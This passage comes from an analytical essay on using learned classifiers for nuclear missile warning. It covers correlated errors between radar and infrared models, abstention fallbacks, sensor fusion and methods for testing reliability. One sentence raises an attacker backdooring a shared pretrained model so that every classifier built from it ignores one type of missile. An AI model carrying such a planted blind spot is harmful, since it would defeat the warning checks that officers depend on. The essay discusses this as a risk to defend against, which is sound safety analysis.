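This matters for Marsh's own estimate of how often dual phenomenology would fail. She assumed that false alarms from the two kinds of sensor were independent and came about once a year in total, and that an accidental war would require two of them to overlap for at least three minutes. An ICBM's flight takes 30 minutes, so the second false alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. The probability of that is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.00005, which gives an average wait of about 19,500 years.

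But faults behind the sensors caused at least two of the six conferences from which she took the annual rate, and a single fault of that kind could display a radar report and an infrared report together. If one false alarm in a hundred showed both reports, the average wait for such an alarm would be about 100 years. The one in a hundred is invented, but even a small share of faults that affect both reports would largely determine the average wait.

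### Whether the lesson applies to learned models

None of these faults involved machine learning. A broken chip and misplaced test data are problems of hardware and procedure, and the remedies were ordinary. We therefore cannot use the incidents to estimate how often a classifier would be wrong or would abstain. The remedies did not end the problem. Marsh wrote in March 1985 that there had been no false alarms since 1980, but she counted only those that reached a threat assessment conference. In testimony that September, GAO said that NORAD was still reporting false events.

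The lesson about routes holds despite the objection, because a component that handles every report can corrupt every report, whether it is a chip, a program or a learned model. A classifier's errors could also be harder to spot than the chip's. The June displays were recognizable as false because the numbers were senseless and differed between command posts. The November display was coherent because someone had designed the scenario to look like an attack, so checking it against the sensors became essential. A classifier that mistook a harmless event for an attack would probably produce a display more like November's, with the same plausible report on every screen.

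GAO also complained in 1985 that NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts did not process data identically. These differences can cause confusion in an emergency, but they can also reveal an error, as they did in June 1980. Putting the same classifier at every post would remove the differences.

A more important difference between the incidents and an abstention is that in November 1979 and June 1980 the sensors had detected no attack, so anyone with direct access to them could settle the matter by looking at an empty screen. After an abstention, the screen shows data that an officer with direct access must still interpret. Marsh describes NORAD staff calling individual sensor sites to confirm a launch, but this helps only if people at the site can interpret the data without the classifier that has just abstained.

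The record also contains much less evidence about missed attacks than about false alarms, because no attack occurred. Hart and Goldwater doubted whether officers who were so good at recognising false data could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. A faulty processor could also delete a real missile from the screen, leaving officers with no alarm to prompt them to call the sensor sites.

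## How shared machine learning could link the two chains

Two classifiers can run on separate computers, use data from different sensors and still make the same mistake because they learned it from the same source. Engineers could find and replace the chip that failed in June 1980. A mistake learned from training data is instead spread over the thousands or millions of numbers that training adjusts, and a wiring diagram of the two chains would not show it.

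Shared components can cause both chains to give the same wrong verdict, or both classifiers to abstain on the same event. Joint errors are more dangerous, because two false launch reports look exactly like a confirmed attack, whereas officers can see a joint abstention. The fallback still fails when both classifiers abstain, because the radar chain produces no verdict to replace the missing infrared one.

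| Shared component | Possible joint error | Possible joint abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated training data | Both mistake a real missile for something harmless | Both find a real missile unlike anything in training |
| Labels from the other sensor | One classifier learns the other chain's mistakes | Both are unsure about the same kind of event |
| Pretrained model | Both ignore a detail that would identify an attack | Both are unsure about events that the original model represents poorly |
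| Novelty detector or threshold method | Both accept a strange event as ordinary | Both flag the same strange event |
| Software, updates and suppliers | Both use wrong times or positions | Both reject all data after a faulty update |
| Fused verdict | One sensor's error decides the only verdict | One abstention removes the only verdict |

### Simulated training data

Mishra and Reiner list the shortage of military training data among the obstacles to military AI, and for missile attacks the shortage is extreme. Developers would have to fill the gap with simulations, which start from assumptions about each foreign missile, such as its thrust, its fuel and how long its motors burn. One program would use those assumptions to calculate the plume's brightness, and another would use them to calculate the path a radar would track.

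Suppose intelligence analysts believe that a new missile burns for 180 seconds, but it burns for only 120. The plume goes out a minute early and the missile accelerates differently, so both classifiers get data that do not match the simulations they were trained on. If the real missile resembles a harmless class in both sets of simulations, both classifiers may label it harmless. If it resembles nothing in either set, both should abstain.

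An experiment with radar images suggests how much a simulator's assumptions matter. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on simulated images alone to recognise ten types of vehicle, then tested them on real images taken from an aircraft. Their two simulators used the same 3D vehicle models and surface materials, but one searches for a fixed list of reflection types and calculates each with an equation, while the other traces rays as they bounce.

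Classifiers trained on images from the first simulator reached 80.58 percent accuracy on the real images, and those trained on images from the second reached 86.35 percent. Both simulators use much the same physical approximations, so fairly small modelling differences were enough to produce the gap. Training on both sets of images raised accuracy to 87.91 percent.

The result shows that a classifier learns its simulator's assumptions. It does not show how often radar and infrared would err together, because the experiment used one kind of sensor and Camus and colleagues did not report whether the two groups of classifiers failed on the same images. Most of the team works for the company that makes both simulators.

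Using two simulators also did not remove errors in the 3D models, because both simulators started from the same ones. Separate infrared and radar simulators would likewise share any errors in an intelligence estimate of a missile if both started from that estimate. More computing power would not correct a wrong estimate. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) adds that even a slow, detailed simulator does not cover the full range of real radar measurements.

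### Labels taken from the other sensor

A classifier learns from labeled examples. Infrared satellites report launches early and over a wide area, so their past reports would be a convenient source of labels for radar tracks. The radar classifier would then learn to predict what the infrared chain had reported, whether or not those reports were right.

A rocket body falling out of orbit, for instance, glows as it enters the atmosphere. Suppose the infrared chain has wrongly labeled 97 percent of such re-entries as launches. A radar classifier trained on those labels would give a typical re-entry track a launch probability of about 0.97. Under Chow's rule with a penalty of 0.05 for abstaining, it would report a launch rather than abstain. The two chains would agree on nearly every re-entry, and a test using the same labels would count the radar classifier's mistakes as correct answers.

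If the infrared chain had labelled only 60 percent of re-entries as launches, the radar classifier would give such events a launch probability of about 0.60 and abstain. These events would probably be ambiguous for a new infrared classifier too, so both might abstain. Labelling mistakes therefore tend to cause joint errors when they are consistent and joint abstentions when they are not.

Labelling infrared events from radar tracks could create a different blind spot. A launch from a direction that no radar faces would leave no radar track. If the developers labelled events without a track as harmless, the infrared classifier would learn to classify launches from those directions as harmless, and the radar could not correct the error. These examples are inferences from how classifiers learn and do not report measured rates.

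### One pretrained model for both sensors

Developers with little data often adapt a large model that has already been trained on other data. If they adapted the same model for both plumes and radar tracks, both classifiers would inherit its way of summarising a series of measurements. When a missile drops one stage and ignites the next, its brightness dips and its acceleration pauses. If the original model smooths out short interruptions as noise, both classifiers may lose a clue that each sensor recorded correctly.

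Most large studies of mistakes shared between models concern language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on a second set of 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first set and 60 percent on the second. Random choices would have matched about 13 and 33 percent of the time, respectively.

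Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even across different companies and architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, so a buyer who chose that pair for diversity would have gained almost none.

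Kim and colleagues' measure does not transfer directly to missile warning, because two classifiers that are both wrong always agree if the only possible verdicts are launch and no launch. The important number is how often both are wrong. Several other studies come closer to measuring that with a correlation coefficient, which is 0 if two models' errors have no linear relation and 1 if they rise and fall together exactly.

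*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five language models on 500 calculation problems and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between pairs of models in which problems they got right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports higher correlations, 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions. The forecasting correlations probably overstate how much the models have in common. Two forecasters who know nothing and always say 50 percent will have perfectly correlated errors, because the outcome is the same for both. Some answers may also have leaked into the models' training data.

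AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions, show the same pattern. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measures the odds that one agent fails when another has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the other has succeeded. This ratio would be 1 if failures were independent. It was at least 18.5 in every condition tested, including when the agents used models from different vendors and worked on the same task without seeing each other's output. If two agents each failed on 10 percent of their tasks, a ratio of 18.5 would mean that both failed on about 5 percent, instead of the 1 percent expected if failures were independent.

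Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and in these tests they all received the same question. Radar and infrared classifiers would receive different measurements, which ought to make their errors less alike, so the numbers from these tests do not apply to them. Even so, two suppliers or two brand names are poor evidence of independence. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) similarly cautions that counting providers or model families may overstate a system's diversity.

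An older experiment with small image classifiers tested possible causes of correlated errors separately. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, 2021) trained pairs of neural networks to recognise handwritten letters. The correlation between a pair's errors was 0.71 when both networks learned from the same images and 0.58 when they learned from separate sets. Changing one network's architecture, or the random numbers it started from, made almost no difference.

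That suggests developers should worry more about shared training data than shared model design. But the separate sets came from the same collection of letters, so the networks still learned from very similar examples. Data from different sources might have lowered the correlation further.

### When both classifiers abstain

The radar and infrared chains could use the same kind of novelty detector even if their classifiers had nothing else in common. Suppose the designers set both detectors to flag anything more unusual than 99 percent of the events in a quiet year. A war might produce hundreds of launches, jamming and debris in one hour, and half the events might exceed that limit in both chains. The detectors would be working as intended, but people would have to interpret much of the attack without either classifier.

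Both chains could also fail to abstain when they should. If both detectors measured novelty with the features of one pretrained model, they might both score a new missile as familiar, and both classifiers would then assign it to a known class. If designers raised the novelty threshold in both chains to spare analysts from constant abstentions, the effect would be similar.

Gottschalk and colleagues give a formula for joint failures that works equally well for joint abstentions. If each classifier abstains on a share *p* of events and the correlation between their abstentions is *ρ*, both abstain on a share

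*p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.05 and no correlation, both classifiers abstain on one event in 400, as in the earlier example. With a correlation of 0.25, both abstain on about one in 70. Over 11,000 harmless events a year, joint abstentions would rise from about 28 to about 158. On each of these events, two second readers would have to replace the two classifiers, and the error rates would depend entirely on how independent those readers were.

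Gottschalk and colleagues' results suggest that abstaining on hard events may not prevent joint errors. They sorted the letters into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were about them. For networks that differed in training data, architecture and starting values, the correlation between errors was 0.27 in the most uncertain group and at least 0.98 in the four most confident groups.

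A classifier that abstained on the uncertain letters would therefore have removed the errors that were least alike and kept the ones that both networks made with confidence. Confident errors were presumably few, and some may have been labeling mistakes, so a correlation near 1 may exaggerate the problem. But the result makes it hard to assume that two classifiers err independently on the events they both classify.

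### Software, updates and suppliers

Both chains need software to convert measurements into times and positions, and one supplier might provide it for both. An ICBM near the end of its boost phase travels at about 7 km per second, so a ten-second clock error in one chain would make their positions for the missile differ by about 70 km. A matching program might then treat the plume and the radar track as separate events, and a real attack would go unconfirmed. If both chains had the same clock error, their reports would match but give the wrong time.

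Researchers who study self-driving cars classify faults like these separately. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) divides the faults of cameras, radars and lidars (laser scanners that measure distance) into hardware, environmental, calibration and software faults, plus combinations of them. Many of the software faults occur inside a sensor's own processing, before any other program combines the data. The researchers' toolkit can simulate 94 kinds of fault, but they don't report how often sensors fail together, so their work is more useful for listing possible faults than for estimating how likely they are.

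A single update could also change both classifiers on the same day. If it altered the format or scale of their input, both novelty detectors might flag everything, and both classifiers would abstain until somebody reversed the update. A subtler fault could cause joint errors that nobody noticed. Tests from before the update would be of little use because they were run on the old software.

A shared supplier could also make deliberate attacks easier. Mishra and Reiner warn that AI systems will become more attractive targets as they become more central to military operations. An attacker who corrupted a pretrained model before delivery could try to make every classifier built from it ignore one type of missile. That would be much harder if the attacker had to corrupt two unrelated models.

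### Cameras and lidar on the road

Different kinds of sensor reduce shared errors. In another of Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments, five networks each received an image of a three-dimensional digit from a different angle. The correlation between their errors averaged about 0.25, compared with about 0.7 for networks that received identical images of letters. But with a correlation of even 0.25, two chains that each gave a false launch report on 1 percent of harmless events would produce a false confirmation on about 0.26 percent of them, 26 times the rate if their errors were independent.

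Gottschalk and colleagues caution that viewing angles are not equivalent to physically different sensors such as cameras, lidar and radar. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on different sensors in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran one detector on camera images and another on lidar data from the same drives, then checked which of 187,544 known objects each found. An object counted as found only if the detector placed it accurately enough and with enough confidence, which probably explains part of the high miss rates.

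| Distance from the car | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All distances | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

Lidar helped a great deal, finding about 42 percent of the objects that the camera detector missed, but it would have found about 60 percent if the misses had been independent. Distance explains some of the overlap, because faraway objects are hard for both sensors to detect. But even within each distance band, both detectors missed the same objects more often than independent detectors would, so other shared difficulties must have contributed.

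The sensors also had different strengths. Among traffic cones, 16.8 percent were found only by the camera detector, compared with 2.9 percent among trucks. Cones are small and reflect few laser pulses, but a camera can pick them out by colour and shape. A satellite and a radar should also have complementary strengths.

Cameras and lidar probably share more physical difficulties than missile-warning sensors do. Both look out from the same car at the same moment, so a parked lorry can hide a pedestrian from both. A satellite and a ground radar usually observe a missile at different times and from different directions.

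However, developers of road vehicles have hundreds of thousands of labelled objects from real streets, whereas developers of missile-warning classifiers would depend heavily on simulation. The radar and infrared classifiers could therefore have less in common physically than those in road vehicles but more in common through training, and the road data don't show which effect would be larger. Cao and colleagues also measured only missed objects. False confirmations, in which both sensors report something that is not there, could follow a different pattern.

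### What a fused verdict hides

Fusing the two sensors' data in one classifier connects the chains more closely than any of these links, because they then produce a single verdict. In many fusion systems for cars, learned weights determine how much the camera and the lidar each contribute at a given place. Cao and colleagues point out that engineers cannot query those weights before they deploy the system, so they cannot say in advance which sensor will carry more weight.

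The weights can also hide a failing sensor because, as Possenti and colleagues note, fusion may compensate for degraded data without identifying the sensor responsible. This compensation is useful in a car that has to keep driving, but an officer who wants confirmation needs to know whether the radar actually detected a missile.

Compensation doesn't always work, either. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) describes tightly fused networks as brittle, because one corrupted sensor can spoil the features computed from all the sensors. Systems that combine separate decisions are easier to repair but discard some of the detail in the raw data. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) proposes a compromise that partly separates the sensors again to restore tolerance of a lost one. It uses three decoders, for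 the camera, lidar and both together, and a program that chooses among them for each object.

Separate results can also help reveal when a fused verdict is wrong. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* that in most failures, the combined prediction had much lower confidence than at least one of the single-sensor branches. A system can use that drop as a signal to abstain, but only if it keeps the branches and compares their confidence with that of the combined prediction.

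### China's early-warning research

China is an example of how fusion could weaken dual phenomenology without anyone deciding to abandon it. It has built both large radars and infrared warning satellites, so it has the equipment to check one against the other. But the Jamestown Foundation argued in an April 2026 study that China probably lacks the safeguard, partly because Chinese researchers are trying to fuse data from several kinds of sensor to make missile detection faster and more accurate.

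The evidence comes mostly from technical papers. Researchers linked to a missile test complex at Korla, in Xinjiang, proposed using fusion to detect ballistic missiles faster and more automatically. Other military researchers designed models that combine a missile's characteristics from several sensors into one output. The study also cites a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. Unlike US military analysts, the Chinese writers worried mainly about missed attacks. More recently, the director of a Rocket Force research office won praise for eliminating security measures that slowed command and control.

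One writer in the Chinese military's newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated nuclear retaliation, and researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false detections by infrared satellites. Chinese specialists' proposals are mostly technical, though, and the Jamestown Foundation infers that China prefers better detection to rules that would slow a response.

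The study lists three signs that would suggest a cross-check survives: fused results serve only as advice, political leaders discuss false alarms more openly, or the system uses "dual algorithms", meaning a separate assessment for each type of sensor. The study found few of these signs in Chinese publications.

Separate assessments are the most useful of the three signs for judging an abstaining classifier, because one verdict would still be available if the other were missing. But they would not prove that the verdicts were independent. Two algorithms trained on the same simulated missiles could assess radar and infrared data separately, and so pass the Jamestown Foundation's test, but still make the same mistakes.

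The study's summary says that China "likely lacks" dual phenomenology, but its conclusion says that secrecy makes a confident judgment difficult and that fusion does not rule out a separate confirmation requirement. This caution is justified because research papers describe what engineers would like to build, while an actual confirmation rule would probably be in classified procedures. The evidence shows an interest in fusion, but it is much weaker support for the claim that Chinese officers would act on a fused verdict alone.

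### The case for fusion

Fusion can reduce noise, keep a system working after it loses a sensor, and detect a missile sooner. The Jamestown Foundation accepts these advantages and says dual phenomenology deliberately gives up some of them to get a second, distinct identification.

Requiring both chains to report a launch can greatly reduce false confirmations. Suppose each chain produces one reading, with an average of 2 for harmless events and 6 for launches and a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier brightness example. If each chain reports a launch when its reading is above 4, it is wrong about 2.3 percent of the time. If the chains' errors are also independent, requiring both reports lowers false confirmations to about 0.05 percent of harmless events but raises missed launches to about 4.5 percent.

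A fused classifier could add the two readings and report a launch when the sum exceeded about 8.6. Its false-launch rate would also be about 0.05 percent, but it would miss only 0.9 percent of launches. The confirmation rule loses information by reducing each reading to yes or no. A launch with readings of 3.9 and 7 fails that rule because 3.9 is just under the threshold, but the fused classifier would report it.

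Combining sensors also improved detection on road data. Cao and colleagues used a standard score out of 100 that penalises both missed objects and false detections. Their camera detector reached 55.0, their lidar detector 65.5, and the best of the four fusion detectors they tested 72.1. Combining only the separate detectors' final scores reached 66.7, so most of the gain came from merging the data earlier.

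But the advantage in the missile example depends on a correct model of the data. Suppose a faulty infrared sensor gives a reading of 30 while the radar gives 2, an ordinary reading for a harmless event. The sum is 32, far above the threshold of 8.6, so the fused classifier reports a launch. Under the confirmation rule, the radar chain reports no launch and the attack remains unconfirmed. A novelty detector could catch a reading as strange as 30, but it might miss a faulty reading of 8, which would still produce a launch verdict when added to the radar's 2.

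A more practical argument for fusion is that a sensor may be lost. If an attacker destroyed the infrared satellites, the ordinary confirmation rule could not be met, however clear the radar data were, but a well-designed fused system could continue with radar alone. However, its display might show "launch, 99 percent" both when two sensors agreed and when only one was working, even though the second case deserves much less trust.

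Fusion could also save time, because weak data from both sensors may be enough for a verdict before either chain could reach one alone. This matters most for a submarine-launched missile, which may leave only about ten minutes after the radar first detects it. Saving time would be a good reason to use a fused verdict to alert command centres or call a conference, where a false alarm does limited harm, but a much weaker reason to use one as confirmation for a nuclear launch. The Jamestown Foundation worries that officers under such time pressure would rely on a confident fused verdict even if the separate assessments were still available.

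## How the fallback could be kept independent and tested

When a classifier abstains, a replacement has to interpret the same sensor's data, because the confirmation rule still requires a verdict from that chain. The replacement could be a set of fixed rules, a trained analyst or another learned model. Any of these could share blind spots with the classifier or with the other sensor's chain, so designers would need to keep the replacement independent of both and test whether it is.

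### Fixed rules and analysts

Fixed rules are probably the easiest replacement, because US warning software already uses them and the designers could leave that software running beside the classifier. Hruby and Miller describe rule-based systems as reliable under well-defined conditions, and give nuclear power plant controls and aircraft autopilots as examples. Such systems can fail badly in conditions that no rule covers, just as a learned model can fail in situations outside its training, so a new kind of missile could defeat both.

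Rules in the two chains can also share assumptions. If the programmers of both chains relied on the same wrong estimate of how long a missile's motors burn, both sets of rules could reject a real missile. But a reviewer can read the rules, find the burn time in both sets and ask where it came from, which nobody can do with the numbers inside a trained model.

The existing software cannot abstain, so to serve as a fallback it would need a third output, "outside the rules", that sends the event to an analyst.

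Analysts can use information that isn't in the rules, but they cost more. A year has 8,760 hours and one person works perhaps 1,800 of them, so keeping one post staffed at all times takes about five people. Two chains with one post each would need about ten people, all of whom would need training.

### More learned models

Another learned model in the same chain is a weaker fallback than its own abstention rate suggests. Suppose two infrared models each abstain on 5 percent of events, with correlation *ρ* between their abstentions. The second model will then abstain on a share 0.05 + 0.95 × *ρ* of the events the first passes to it. Gottschalk and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 between the errors of networks trained on separate sets of images. If abstentions were as strongly correlated as those errors, the second model would abstain on 60 percent of those events. For it to answer nine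 in ten, the correlation would have to be only about 0.05.

Using separate data, base models and suppliers should lower the correlation between the two models' errors, but real launches are scarce. If the developers split the launch data between the models, each has fewer examples to learn from and will probably be less accurate. If they fill the gap with simulations, they have to pay for a second simulator built on different assumptions.

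Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, suggests training an algorithm on past false alerts so that it could quickly check whether a new alert was real. There are too few serious false alerts to train on. Marsh counted six threat assessment conferences in seven years, with several unrelated causes. Those cases would be more useful as a test that any proposed reader has to pass.

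Hays proposes three fully independent AI systems, one for daily use and two that operators would keep isolated and consult only during a heightened alert. He cites Project Maven as a precedent, a Pentagon program that uses AI to find objects in surveillance data. Several vendors trained separate models for it, and the program compared their outputs. Hays wants decision-makers to see where the systems disagree instead of receiving only a single consensus.

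Isolation would protect the two reserve systems from a faulty update or an intruder, but not from a mistake that all three systems had learned from the same simulated missiles. The reserves would also have no track record on ordinary events unless someone regularly ran recorded data through them. Hays says the idea needs more study and testing. Showing the disagreement between the systems is the most useful part of his proposal, because an officer who sees one "launch" and two abstentions knows more than an officer who sees only the result of a vote.

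### Separate records and direct lines

A command post can apply the confirmation rule only if each report records which sensor supplied the data, which reader interpreted them and when. The report must also distinguish four results: launch, no launch, abstention, and no view of the area. If the last three all appear as a blank field, an officer cannot tell a finding of no launch from a lack of information. These records would be easy to add, but they would give officers more to read in the few minutes available.

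Direct lines to the sensor sites, which helped to expose the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, cost more. For the lines to be useful after the classifier abstains, each site would need its own simple display, such as a graph of a plume's brightness or a radar track with its predicted impact point. The display would need separate software, because the classifier used at headquarters would abstain at the site too.

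The designers must also decide when the second reader should run. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an incident that gives a reason not to wait for an abstention. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the one in charge could not transmit its commands. A separate device could warn of low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded its signal unless both control computers had failed.

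A second reader that receives only the events on which the classifier abstains has a similar weakness, because it never checks the events that the classifier confidently gets wrong. Running it on every event would solve this, but somebody would then have to resolve the disagreements. Suppose the classifier falsely reports a launch on 1 percent of harmless events and the second reader on 3 percent, and their errors are independent. They would disagree on about 4 percent of harmless events, or about 430 of the 11,000 a year, which is nearly as many as the 500 abstentions in the earlier example.

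### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Two complex programs are hard to trust as a pair because nobody knows the covariance of their errors. Littlewood and Rushby showed how to avoid this problem when one channel is very simple. Their example is Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its designers had to show that it would fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system uses hard-wired circuits and does much less, so it might contain no design faults.

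Call the complex channel A and let *p*A be the probability that it fails on a given demand. Channel B is perfect if there is no demand on which it would fail, and *p*B is the probability that it is not perfect. Both channels can fail together only if B is imperfect. In that case, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A does. The result is

P(both fail) ≤ *p*A × *p*B.

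The probability that A fails can be multiplied by the probability that B contains a fault, because B either contains a fault or does not, whatever the demand. A's failure on a hard demand therefore does not change the probability that B contains a fault. Two ordinary failure rates cannot be multiplied in this way. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1 percent chance of containing a fault, the probability that both fail is at most 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001.

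That figure leaves out causes that could make both channels fail at once, such as a misunderstanding of what the system is for. Littlewood and Rushby add a term for these and suggest 0.00001, a limit that British nuclear regulators recommend for claims about common causes. The total is then about 0.00002, so even a flawless second channel would only halve the total. Missile-warning chains that relied on the same intelligence estimates would probably need a much larger term.

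In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect". That standard may be more realistic for warning software, but it is still demanding.

### Why the bound covers false confirmation but not missed attacks

At Sizewell B, either system can shut the reactor down, so shutdown fails only if both fail. The confirmation rule for missile warning instead requires both chains to report a launch, so the bound applies to false confirmation.

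Suppose a complex classifier in one chain falsely reports a launch on 0.1 percent of harmless events. The other chain uses a simple rule, and there is a 1 percent chance that at least one possible harmless event would make the rule report a launch. The probability that both chains report a launch on a given harmless event is then at most 0.001 percent.

An attack is missed if either the classifier or the rule makes an error. If the classifier misses 0.1 percent of attacks and the rule has a 1 percent chance of missing one, the probability of a missed attack is at most 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011. That is 1,100 times the probability of two independent errors at the same rates, which is 0.00001. Even a perfect rule would not catch the attacks that the classifier missed.

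A program that never reported a launch would be perfect at avoiding false reports, but it would miss every real launch. Littlewood and Rushby use separate probabilities of imperfection for the two kinds of error, and assessors of a warning system would have to do the same.

The approach is especially attractive for abstentions because a simple rule's chance of imperfection is the same on strange events as on ordinary ones. In the earlier example, when the infrared and radar chains shared all their odd events, the radar's false-launch rate rose to 9.1 percent on the events where the infrared classifier abstained. An ordinary second reader's error rate might rise on those events too. If a simple rule with a 1 percent chance of imperfection read the infrared data instead, the probability of a false confirmation would be at most 0.091 × 0.01, or about 0.0009.

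### What "perfect" means for a new event

However, "perfect" means correct against a specification, and the specification may not fit the event. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank. A monitor had received data showing the aircraft rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. Its specification classed such a rate as impossible, so it registered a fault in the data link and triggered a reset. The monitor worked as specified, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast.

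A simple radar rule might report an attack whenever an object follows a ballistic path that ends in North America. Engineers could prove that the software applies this rule without error. But a rocket body falling out of orbit or a test missile that was going to fall short might still satisfy the rule, while a glider that changed course would not.

Littlewood and Rushby accept this limit. They treat the match between a specification and the real world as a question of reliability, not perfection, because it varies from case to case. The match is likely to be worst on the unusual events that make a classifier abstain. The figure of 0.0009 therefore covers programming faults but not a rule that is wrong about a new missile, and only a test on unusual events can show how serious that problem is.

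### A joint test

The test has to directly measure how often the fallback is wrong when the classifier abstains. Both chains would store their raw data on every event. Testers would collect the events on which the infrared classifier abstained, run the radar chain on them, and count how often it was wrong. They would then run the infrared chain on the events where the radar classifier abstained. Any second reader would have to take the same test without seeing the classifier's probabilities, because an analyst who knows that the classifier gave a launch a probability of 0.90 is no longer giving an independent opinion.

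The correct answers have to come from outside both chains, for instance from launch announcements, later intelligence or a catalogue of objects in orbit. Otherwise, one chain's mistakes could be recorded as correct answers.

If the radar makes no errors in *n* of these events, and the events are independent, the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that its true error rate on such events is below about 3/*n*. A radar with a true error rate of *r* gets all *n* events right with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*r*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

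| Upper bound on the error rate | Events needed, with no errors | Time at 500 abstentions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 30 | 3 weeks |
| 1% | About 300 | 7 months |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 6 years |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | 60 years |

Testing would expose a bad fallback faster than it could confirm a good one. If the radar's error rate were 9.1 percent, testers would have about a 94 percent chance of seeing at least one error in 30 events. A radar with a true error rate of 0.2 percent would still have about a 45 percent chance of making at least one error in 300 events. With one error, testers would need about 475 events to support the same 1 percent bound.

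Testing false confirmation itself would take far longer. The testers would need about 10,000 events, or 20 years of abstentions, to show that the radar and the second reader both falsely report a launch on fewer than 0.03 percent of them. They could look for signs of dependence sooner by comparing the two readers' scores instead of their verdicts. With 300 events, a correlation of more than about 0.11 between the scores would be unlikely to arise by chance. A lower correlation would not prove independence, because the readers could still fail together on a rare kind of event.

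The events also have to be independent of one another. Three hundred tracks from one broken-up satellite are closer to one trial than to 300. If the events came in groups of ten that the radar always got right or wrong together, 300 of them would count as 30, and the bound would be 10 percent rather than 1 percent.

The mix of events in the test matters too. Suppose 290 of the 300 events are reflections and ten are unfamiliar rockets. The overall bound is still 1 percent, but for the rockets alone, ten correct answers show only that the error rate is below about 26 percent. Testers would have to report results separately for each kind of event, though they would have the fewest examples of the kinds that matter most.

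### Why simulated events prove less

The test, like training, would have to use simulated nuclear attacks because a sample of real ones can't be collected. Hruby and Miller note that warning system failures are also so rare that developers would have to construct examples of them carefully.

A simulator can produce a million attacks overnight. If the radar detected all of them, its miss rate by the formula would be below three in a million, but only for attacks like the simulated ones. Littlewood and Rushby call a test statistically valid only if each case is as likely to appear in the test as in real operation and the answers used to score the test are reliable. They think such testing can support claims of failure rates as low as about one in 10,000. Nobody knows how likely each case is in a nuclear attack.

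Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the simulator misrepresents a new missile, and that the radar would then miss half of the real missiles of that type. The probability of missing such a missile is at least 5 percent, and running more simulated attacks would not reduce it. The problem is worse if the testers use the simulator that produced the classifier's training data, because the test would repeat any mistake the classifier had learned from it.

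Simulations are much better at finding faults than at ruling them out. If the radar misses a plausible simulated attack, the designers have something to fix. A separate team could write the test simulator and vary its assumptions widely, for instance by letting a missile's motors burn for 100 to 200 seconds. That would at least show which assumptions the fallback depends on.

### Keeping analysts in practice

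Analysts who worked only on abstentions would be at real risk of the loss of skill that McDonnell and colleagues warned of. If five analysts shared 500 abstentions a year, each would read about two a week, nearly all of them harmless. How fast a missile-warning analyst's skill would fade is an open question.

Analysts could also read a sample of the events that the classifier answers. Ten extra events a shift would give them regular practice and show their error rate on ordinary events. Comparing that rate with their error rate on events where the classifier abstains would show whether those events are also harder for analysts.

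Analysts would have to practise on simulated attacks. They should do so on separate equipment, because exercise data in the live system caused the false alarm of November 1979. This is less realistic than an unannounced exercise on the live display, since analysts will know that no real attack is under way and may perform better than they would under real pressure. Hays writes that human oversight often collapses under time pressure, overload and too much trust in automation, so practice sessions and tests should at least impose the real time limits.

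### Certifying the pair

In 2021, Hruby and Miller wrote that methods for testing and validating AI were at a very early stage and not yet good enough for AI to be used safely in military systems. Five years later, according to Hays, no dedicated body has the legal power to certify AI for nuclear command systems. He calls existing oversight "woefully inadequate" because it was not designed for systems whose behaviour can change over time.

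Hays proposes a national certification authority with experts from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, federally funded research centres and civilian life. It would set minimum standards for performance, robustness, explainability and cybersecurity, oversee independent tests, and review each stage of deployment. A system would need a new certificate whenever its model or operating environment changed materially. Hays offers this as one promising approach and says the authority's design needs more study.

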